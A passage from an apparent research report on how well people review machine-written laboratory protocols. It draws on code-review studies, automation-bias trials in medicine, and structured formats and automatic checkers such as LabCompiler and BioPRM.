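Software teams have long recorded how fast people review code and how many defects they find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviewing speed affected the share of defects removed, even after adjusting for developer ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. That rate doesn't carry over to laboratory protocols, because a line of code isn't equivalent to a protocol step. The developers were also checking work they had written themselves, whereas a scientist has to understand a model's draft before checking it.

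CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, an article about a large study by a vendor of review software, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, 400 at most, at under 500 lines an hour. This advice is weaker than it looks because it relies on the number of defects found per line. In the table above, that kind of measure falls by more than half from the short protocol to the long one, but it would also fall if longer documents had fewer defects per line. Speed has a similar problem, since some reviews are slow because the reviewer found many defects and had to stop to write them up.

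The software evidence closest to protocol review comes from a study that included prose documents. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) studied 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Germany: 145 of specifications (typically 24 pages long), 94 of designs and 101 of code. They estimated how strongly document length and reviewers' preparation hours were each related to the number of defects found. Each coefficient below is the change in the second quantity, in standard deviations, when the first rises by one standard deviation.

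| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length → preparation effort | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Preparation effort → defects found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Length → defects found, in total | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Reviewers barely adjusted their preparation to the length of a specification. Length explains only about 3% of the variation in preparation effort for specifications, 8% for code and 24% for designs (the square of the first coefficient in each case). A fixed half-hour therefore seems a fair simplification, at least for prose documents.

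More preparation was associated with more defects found, but with diminishing returns, as the assumed curve would predict. Preparation also levelled off as documents got longer. Laitenberger and colleagues attributed this to fatigue, mainly because their other explanation, a cap on the number of reviewers, didn't fit what they knew of the company. They didn't measure fatigue, and deadlines might explain the plateau equally well. The total number of defects in each document was also unknown, so the share that reviewers missed can't be calculated.

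### Later steps and rarer defects

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that attention fades during a review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review five short code files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. The odds of finding one defect, a condition that failed to cover a borderline case, were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of people found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing command that should have ended a block of code. Participants also spent less time on the last file than on the first.

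The five files had only 44 to 63 lines each, so attention seems to fade even in a short review, though not for every kind of defect. The last steps of a laboratory protocol often include measurement, analysis and waste disposal, so a reviewer who has to stop early would do better to read them before the routine preparation.

Data from real projects show the same pattern, but a smaller effect. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Yet the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose only from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth, so comments are evidently a poor measure of whether a review prevents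 defects.

Reviewers may catch more if they first see the parts most likely to need attention. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test with 29 expert reviewers in which software moved the files most likely to need attention to the front. Reviewers made 23% more comments, and their recall of the files that needed attention rose by 8%. A protocol is harder to rearrange because each step depends on earlier ones, but someone could mark the riskiest steps for reviewers to check first.

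Defects may also be easier to miss when they are rare. In visual-search experiments, people looking for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan generally miss a larger share when targets seldom appear. Searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from working through a protocol, but signal detection theory suggests why the effect might carry over. Suppose each step gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion, which averages two standard deviations higher for defective steps than for sound ones. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object only when the suspicion exceeds

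1 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/2

standard deviations above the average for sound steps, where *p* is the share of steps that are defective.

| Share of steps that are defective | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 60 | 15% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows and only becomes more reluctant to object. So if models improve until a typical 60-step draft has one defect, a sensible reviewer might miss most of the remaining defects. The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for a step that could injure someone. Reviewers who give more weight to misses would object more readily and find more defects. A laboratory could also slip an occasional draft with planted defects into the queue, which would make defects less rare and let the laboratory measure the detection rate.

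### When output doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the typical request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

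| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. There seems to be a limit to how much careful review each person does, with the extra requests approved quickly or handled by software. A reviewer can read a request carefully and approve it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

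The share of requests that the company accepted drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (a "revert") fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that it can't rule out slower damage. A revert happens only if a change is defective, review misses the defect, and someone later notices and decides to undo the change. The revert rate is therefore roughly

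share defective × share that review misses × share of those that someone undoes

If 10% of changes are defective, review misses 40% of the defective ones, and developers revert half of those missed, the revert rate is 2%. The rate is still 2% if review misses 80% but developers revert only a quarter, because they are busier or prefer to patch the problem. It is also 2% if review misses 80% and developers still revert half, but AI has halved the share of defective changes. A flat revert rate can therefore occur with good review, bad review of better code, or bad review whose results nobody has noticed yet.

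Bug-fix requests per developer at the company rose 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. Some of the fixes may have been for old problems. After making a change labelled as AI-written, developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to add a feature, by almost the same margin. The researchers couldn't link fixes to the code that needed them.

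Laboratories have even less reason to take comfort from a flat failure rate, since a missing control needn't make a run fail.

The decline in review at this company seems to have come mainly from volume, rather than from people trusting machine-written code more than their colleagues' code. For the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written requests were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result across 224 organisations. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted requests, but the gap disappeared once the data were weighted by contributor. Habits clearly differ elsewhere, as *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review.

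### When a longer protocol is easier to check

Length can also help a reviewer. In the protein assay, replacing "mix well" with "shake the plate for 30 seconds, then wait ten minutes" makes the draft longer but gives the reviewer times to check against the manual.

Suppose a short draft omits four necessary details, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each omission. On average, the reviewer misses 3.2 of them. A longer draft supplies all four details but gets one wrong. Even if the extra text leaves the reviewer so little time that the chance of catching a wrong value is only 26%, the reviewer misses an average of 0.74 defects. The longer draft is better here, even though the reviewer checks each line less closely. The advantage shrinks if the model gets more of the details wrong, or if the added text distracts the reviewer from defects elsewhere. A wrong value can also do more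 harm than an omission, because an experienced technician may supply the missing detail correctly but follow the wrong value.

Consistent with this argument, Rahman and colleagues found that later bug fixes were least common after pull requests of around ten files, and more common after both very small and very large ones. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. But developers may also make many of these changes in a hurry, to code that was already causing trouble, so the pattern doesn't show that adding context would prevent bugs.

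The effect of a protocol's length depends on why it is long. Twenty fully detailed steps may be as long as 60 terse ones, but a reviewer has far fewer pairs of steps to compare. Extra length sometimes adds nothing. When Goel and colleagues trained their model against rubrics, its plans grew much longer until they imposed the 750-word limit. The plans grew partly because a longer answer is more likely to touch on something in the rubric.

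### Splitting the review

If three reviewers divide a 60-step protocol and each spends 30 minutes on 20 steps, they again have 1.5 minutes per step and, on the assumed curve, a 60% detection rate. The gain comes from the extra hour of total review time. One reviewer who splits a single half-hour into three sittings may be fresher for the last steps but still has only 0.5 minutes per step.

The three reviewers see only the pairs within their own parts, which is 3 × 190 = 570 of the 1,770. The other 1,200, about two-thirds, span two parts, and nobody compares them. Suppose part one prepares 5 mL of a buffer, part two uses 2 mL and part three uses 4 mL. Each part looks fine, but the buffer runs out. Reviewers can miss hazards in the same way. If the guanidine lysis buffer is in one reviewer's part and the bleach is in another's, neither has a reason to object.

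A single reader can overlook such conflicts too. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with more working memory tended to find more of the defects that span several places in the code, but the link was weak for other defects. Fregnan and colleagues deliberately avoided connections between distant files in their own test, so their results can't show how position affects the detection of defects that span several places.

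The best place to split a protocol is where little passes from one part to the next, such as after a purification that leaves only a rack of tubes. Each part can then begin with a list of what it receives, including the number of samples, their volume, the liquid they are in and the temperature. One reviewer checks that the first part produces what is listed, and the next checks that it is enough for the second part. Someone still has to follow each shared reagent through the whole draft, adding up the volumes and looking for dangerous combinations, but following a dozen reagents is much less work than comparing 1,200 pairs. Software can do some of this tracing. Li and colleagues' software checks for conflicts between steps, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic score for protocols doesn't yet capture such dependencies.

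## Automation bias in approving fluent plans

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a defective draft because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it is usually right. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, where researchers give doctors advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often the doctors follow it. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with scientists approving laboratory protocols.

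### Automation bias and similar habits

Suppose a model drafts a staining protocol that leaves cells in a dye for 60 minutes when 10 would be right. A reviewer with automation bias thinks 60 sounds long but assumes the model has a reason.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, and it needn't involve a machine. A reviewer who already believes the draft is sound finds a paper that uses the same dye, takes it as support and doesn't notice that the paper's staining time was much shorter. In anchoring, the first figure people see pulls their own estimate towards it. A reviewer who would have written 10 minutes without seeing the draft changes its 60 minutes to 40 and believes the correction is strict.

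Some people instead distrust machines too much, a habit called disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on disuse and names false alarms as a frequent cause.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow advice that is wrong. (Researchers call these errors of omission and commission, but this report uses those terms for defects in the protocol.) Suppose software checks the protein-assay draft and reports that its units are consistent. A reviewer who relaxes at that point may never notice the missing blanks. If the software also recommends the wrong wavelength, the reviewer may accept it.

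The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both failures in aviation and monitoring tasks that used older kinds of automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an example of the first failure in medical imaging, where incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without it.

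### Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from a model they knew was right most of the time. In the first, 192 non-specialists each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, questioned an older OpenAI model, then answered again. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

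Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after consulting the model, which scored 75% on its own. The published counts imply that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model's answer was right and 38% of the time (72 of 192) when it was wrong. The 38% overstates how well participants caught the model's errors, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several questions. A reviewer can question a model about its draft in the same way, but this won't expose an error that the model repeats consistently.

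Participants would have scored higher by accepting all of the model's answers, so deferring to it was sensible on average. But a reviewer who accepts everything adds nothing, so the useful measure for sign-off is how well people do when the model is wrong.

The second study gave people more time and let them look things up. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions the model had written to guide their research. The model was again right 75% of the time. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 who did.

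After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims may have raised people's confidence in its conclusion. A protocol invites this mistake because most of its steps are usually correct. If one of 20 checkable claims is wrong and a reviewer checks five at random, all five will be correct 75% of the time. A reviewer who started with a 50% suspicion that the draft contained one such error should still have a suspicion of about 43% after five clean checks:

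(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

Many people would feel far more reassured than that. Checking the most important claims, rather than the easiest to look up, would make a clean result more meaningful.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The participants in those studies weren't experts, but doctors have shown the same weakness in trials. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

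Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice was wrong in only half of the second group's cases, so if performance on the other half was unaffected, scores fell by about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the fall could have been larger if everyone had used the advice.

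An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience matters. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the radiologists' scores by level of experience.

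| People and task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, two-choice questions | 55% | about 82% | about 38% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| AI-trained physicians, diagnosis | – | 84.9% | 73.3% (wrong in half the cases) |

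The rows use different tasks and scoring, so only comparisons within a row, or among the radiologists, are useful. The missing no-advice figures matter because a case that a model gets wrong may also be hard for a doctor working alone. Even the non-experts' 55% covers all the questions, not just those the model got wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

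Advice from a model can still improve accuracy overall when some of it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer and its citations and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The model made its errors naturally; the researchers didn't plant them.

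In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of those cases, or 35%. Those 17 are 2.3% of all 736 decisions, so the problem can look large or small depending on the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation-bias rate of about 7% for pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample. That rate is 38 harmful reversals out of all 560 assessments made with AI, not the share of wrong advice that pathologists followed. Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, of which there were 29. Time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

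### How far expertise protects a reviewer

Wrong advice lowered very experienced radiologists' accuracy by almost 37 points, though they resisted it better than beginners did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or gave experts a task unlike their own. When experts did their usual kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

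A scientist approving a protocol in their own field should therefore do better than the non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' studies. But a plan often covers more than one field. A cell biologist may be an expert in the culture steps but a beginner in mass spectrometry, and the draft doesn't mark which steps fall outside their expertise.

The error rates in the trials also differ from those in daily work. When advice is wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, people have many chances to become suspicious. Real stakes and familiar work probably reduce automation bias, while rare errors probably increase it. Nobody knows which effect is larger without a trial on protocols.

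### Does fluent writing raise trust?

A test of whether fluency sways reviewers has to keep the protocol's content fixed. If a polished protocol also includes more controls, reviewers may be right to prefer it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The nearest evidence concerns explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, summarises a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. These were the largest changes the researchers saw. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady despite convincing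 explanations for wrong answers, while medical students deferred more to the AI.

Orson Xu, who led the experiment, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as evidence. In Yao and colleagues' study, experts and non-specialists differed in a similar way over one model's lung-cancer plans. However, an explanation contains reasons as well as good prose, so neither result shows the effect of fluency alone.

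Digital Health Insights reports an MIT Media Lab study with the same limitation. People read medical answers without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They found the model's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when those answers were inaccurate. The answers differed in content as well as style, and the readers were members of the public rather than scientists.

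Citations may influence experts more than polished sentences do. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, some physicians began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions, or physicians who were already inclined to change their minds. Citations could still mislead protocol reviewers in the same way, because a real paper can support the general method while the draft's temperature or concentration comes from somewhere else.

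A good experiment on fluency would give one group of reviewers a polished version of a protocol with planted errors and another group a clumsy version with identical steps, quantities and omissions. Researchers would tell half of each group that a colleague wrote the protocol and the other half that a model did, to separate the effect of the prose from the effect of the stated author. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share of planted errors caught would take about 350 judgements per version, or 35 reviewers who each look for ten errors, if their judgements are independent.

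*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a radiology study in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate regardless of its label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be deference to any confident adviser, and putting "written by AI" at the top of a protocol may not make people check it more carefully. The review records of the software company that doubled its output also suggest this.

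### What people say about their trust

Surveys, such as the one in the LabSafety Bench paper, can record how much scientists say they trust a model's suggestions, but not how they behave when reviewing them. A scientist may honestly report being sceptical and still approve a tidy draft at the end of the working day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. But people were also less likely to make corrections that required extra effort, and asking people how much they trust AI wouldn't reveal that.

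Feeling well informed is also a poor guide to understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. A better check is to ask a reviewer to explain, without looking at the draft, why the protocol includes each control.

### Approving a finished plan

The reviewer of a machine-written protocol usually starts with a complete plan. Doctors in these trials could form their own diagnosis from the case, but a reviewer would have to design the experiment to get a comparable independent answer. Few people will take the time to do that when they already have a plausible plan.

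Most drafts may also be sound, and reviewing them delays the work. Suppose 5% of drafts have a defect that would ruin the experiment, and a careful half-hour review catches 40% of those defects. If a ruined experiment wastes two working days, or 16 hours, the review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.40 × 16 = 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes, which is less time than it takes. If a ruined experiment wastes three weeks, or 120 hours, the same review saves an average of 2.4 hours.

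Approving a cheap, harmless experiment after a quick look may therefore be good judgement, not bias. The calculation leaves out hazards and experiments that run normally but give a misleading result, either of which can be much worse than losing the bench time. It also assumes that everyone's time counts equally, although the reviewer spends the half-hour and somebody else later loses the three weeks.

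The approval form can make this worse. If approving takes one click and objecting takes a written report, reviewers face the kind of extra effort that discouraged corrections in the 2,784-person experiment. Letting reviewers mark a step as doubtful in a few words would make objecting easier, but whoever wrote the request would have to deal with more vague objections.

Long use of a model may also weaken the skills reviewers need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of AI support. Scientists who stop writing protocols might similarly become worse at noticing what is missing from one, but this is only an analogy, and research on such effects is at an early stage.

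### Remedies and their costs

The safeguard with the most direct support is for reviewers to write down what they expect before they see the plan. In the Columbia experiment, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance.

A protocol reviewer could read only the purpose of the experiment and spend five minutes listing the controls, critical conditions and hazards they expect, without writing a whole rival plan. For the protein assay, a list such as "standards, blanks, time for the colour to develop, acidic reagent" would expose three of the draft's four defects. Finding the fourth, a shortage of dye, would still require arithmetic. The list takes up a sixth of a half-hour review, and it can't include a control that the reviewer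 doesn't know about.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always improve the result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial had too few wrong AI answers to be a strong test of whether deciding first protects against them.

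When clinicians answered before the AI, each case took about a minute longer, but the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions. The clinicians' answers also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a model should leave their own list out of the request, because the model may repeat it.

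Reviewers can also ask the model for the case against the draft. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants did better when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. For a protocol, reviewers could ask the model for the strongest reasons the experiment might fail. Some of those reasons will be false alarms that take time to investigate. Asking the model what to check may be less useful, since experts judged only about 40% of the research questions in the second study likely to help.

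Warnings work better when they point to particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much the accuracy figure and the traffic light each contributed, and a green light could increase trust in an error that all the models share.

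General training is less reassuring, because the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when given wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but payment alone may not be enough to reduce it. Some of the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study received $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose. A laboratory that holds reviewers responsible for errors should also avoid judging them on how quickly they finish reviews. Strict personal blame has a drawback too, since reviewers can protect themselves by objecting to everything.

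Planting errors in some drafts measures how often reviewers catch them. It might also correct misplaced trust, because people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas a new reviewer could be shown a few convincing errors early on. The evidence that this would help is indirect, and too many planted errors could make reviewers distrust sound drafts.

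Measuring a detection rate near 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted defects. With three defects per draft and half an hour per review, that is 31 drafts and more than 15 hours of reviewing, plus the time to prepare the drafts. The laboratory must also make sure nobody carries out a draft with planted defects. Spreading the test over a year and several reviewers would make it practical, but it would then measure the group's detection rate rather than any one reviewer's.

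The drug development framework in *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human review as a control that an organisation has to validate as part of the workflow. Before counting reviewers' signatures as a safeguard, a laboratory that applied this to protocols would need evidence that its reviewers catch defects.

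## Whether structured formats and automatic checks help reviewers

A reviewer has to combine figures from three steps to notice that the protein assay runs out of dye. A computer is better suited to this calculation than a person, but a simple program can't do it from ordinary sentences, because the volume per well is in one step, the number of wells is in another and nothing links them. A structured protocol links them by using fixed fields or code.

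### The protein assay in fixed fields

XDL, the chemical description language, is a structured format for chemical synthesis. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), the writer declares the reagents and vessels, then lists commands such as Add, Stir and Filter. The Chempiler program combines this list with a map of the laboratory's connected equipment to produce instructions for those machines. LabOP, which Bartley and colleagues published in 2023, is a similar format for biology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as supporting both human-readable procedures and automated execution, so a reviewer and a robot could in principle work from the same file.

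Steps 1 and 3 of the protein assay might look like this in fixed fields. The layout is simplified and isn't actual XDL or LabOP code.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 3, adding | Step 3, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Prepare solution | Transfer liquid | Mix |
| Material | Dye reagent | Dye reagent | Contents of each well |
| From | – | Bottle A | – |
| To | Bottle A | 54 wells of plate 1 | – |
| Amount | 5 mL | 200 µL per well | – |
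| Method | – | – | (empty) |
| Duration | – | – | (empty) |

With the protocol in fixed fields, a program can multiply 54 by 200 µL and report that bottle A is 5.8 mL short. The missing mixing time also shows up as an empty field. In the original draft, "mix well" looked complete, so reviewers had to recognize for themselves that the time was missing. Fixed fields make some omissions visible, which is the best reason to expect them to help people as well as software.

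A structured format helps reviewers notice missing details only if unknown fields stay empty. A model required to fill every field may invent a mixing time, and the reviewer then has to question a plausible number instead of seeing a blank. Li and colleagues don't allow their software, LabCompiler, to insert a default for an unknown number. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a volume that the source didn't specify is also left blank.

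### What a program can find

| Defect in the assay | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| The dye runs out | Find it by adding up the volumes |
| A step uses a solution that no step prepares or lists | Find it, because the material is undefined |
| No mixing time | Find it, if the format requires a duration |
| No acid warning | Find it, if the reagent's entry links to its safety data |
| No blank wells | Find it, if someone has written a rule that this assay needs them |
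| Reading at 465 nm | Probably miss it, if the plate reader can measure at 465 nm |
| Blank wells with the wrong liquid in them | Probably miss it |

The last defect is a poor choice of control. Suppose the samples are dissolved in a buffer that contains detergent, which can turn the dye blue. If the draft fills the blank wells with plain water, it satisfies a rule that requires blanks, and the volumes add up. But subtracting the water reading doesn't remove the detergent's colour from the sample readings, so the protein readings come out too high. The blanks should contain the same buffer as the samples. Someone could write a rule for that too, but only after thinking of the problem, and a new experiment may need a control that no rule covers.

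Formats also differ in how much they let a program check. *Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics* (2017) criticises several earlier languages for treating each sample as a "labelled black-box". Its own language has fewer operations but tracks the amounts and concentrations of chemicals as they react, so a program can test whether a mixture meets a stated requirement. *PRISM* similarly complains that protocol descriptions in general offer little help in checking, before a run, whether the steps are physically possible.

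A fixed vocabulary can also distort a procedure. Autoprotocol, another structured format, defines 35 types of operation. *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (2021) used a broader list based on Autoprotocol, and its annotators gave each laboratory step the closest type, or a general one if nothing fitted. A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell how well it fits the step. LabCompiler reduces this problem by keeping the original sentence beside each operation.

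Translating prose into fields can also introduce errors. When Qiu and colleagues had two models convert protocol steps into robot commands, the results scored 85.6 and 83.7 out of 100 for faithfulness to the source. One conversion included every action needed to change a culture's medium, in the right order, but named the wrong medium. A check of the command's structure would not have caught the mistake. Reviewers therefore need to compare a structured protocol with the original, or at least with its most important sentences, before approving it.

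### Finding a defect and repairing it

LabCompiler, which Li and colleagues described in October 2026, checks a protocol before translating it for machines. A language model looks for a defect and proposes the smallest repair it can. The software tests whether the repair fixes the defect without changing the rest of the protocol. If not, the model tries again, up to 12 times. The software leaves an ambiguity to a person when the available evidence doesn't justify a particular reading.

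The team tested LabCompiler and several general models on 2,000 altered protocols, 500 for each of four defect types. Each model had to name the defect type and repair the defect. Two language models, one of which was also being tested, scored each repair as 0, 1 or 2, and the team converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Type of defect | GPT-5.6 Sol: type correct | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | LabCompiler: type correct | LabCompiler: repair score |
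|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Conflict between steps | 48.4% | 55.3 | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The LabCompiler columns are for a version that had also learned from 400 corrected examples.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was good at recognising that a step was missing but poor at putting it back. It is easier to see that a labelling reaction should be stopped before the wash than to know which reagent to use, at what concentration and for how long. A repair score of 39.0 is an average, so it could come from 39% of the repairs being fully right and the rest wrong, or from 78% being half right.

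Ambiguity was harder still, partly because of how the test works. If someone has replaced "500 µL" with "an appropriate amount", the original figure may be nowhere in the text. A model that sensibly asked the scientist for the volume would presumably get no credit for a repair.

Software can also detect a defect without naming its type correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher for repairing conflicts than for naming them, so it must have at least partly repaired some conflicts it had miscategorized. Because every test protocol had a defect, the scores don't measure how often the software would "repair" a sound protocol.

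The extra training examples came from the same process as the test protocols, so LabCompiler may have learned how the team introduces errors. A second test, which makes this less worrying, used 259 natural errors that domain experts had identified and corrected in protocols by student teams in the iGEM competition. LabCompiler named 76.8% of the error types correctly, compared with 43.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it runs on. It scored 55.5 for repairs, compared with 39.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But this set contains only errors that the experts noticed and could reliably correct, so it can't show whether software finds what experts overlook, which is the main thing a laboratory would want from a second reader.

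These results mean the software helps reviewers more by pointing out problems than by fixing them. Even a wrong fix can help if it is marked. For example, if the software inserts a quenching step with the wrong reagent and marks the change, the reviewer doesn't have to notice that a step was missing and can check whether the reagent is suitable. If the change is unmarked, the protocol looks complete and the reviewer may overlook the error because the new step seems plausible.

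LabCompiler records the problem, the evidence and the correction for each accepted change. Marking these changes could let a reviewer spend more time on the steps that need it. It could also draw attention away from the unmarked text, where any defect the software missed will usually be.

### How many warnings are right

BioPRM, which Shao and colleagues also described in October 2026, flags suspicious steps and protocols but doesn't repair them. In a comparison with other models on protocols of up to seven steps, BioPRM flagged 79.6% of the defective protocols and 9.4% of the sound ones. GPT-6-luna, a general model working only from instructions, flagged 75.2% of the defective protocols and 42.8% of the sound ones.

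About half of the test protocols were defective. If a laboratory's drafts are better than that, more of the warnings will be wrong. Suppose 20% of drafts are defective. The share of GPT-6-luna's warnings that are right is

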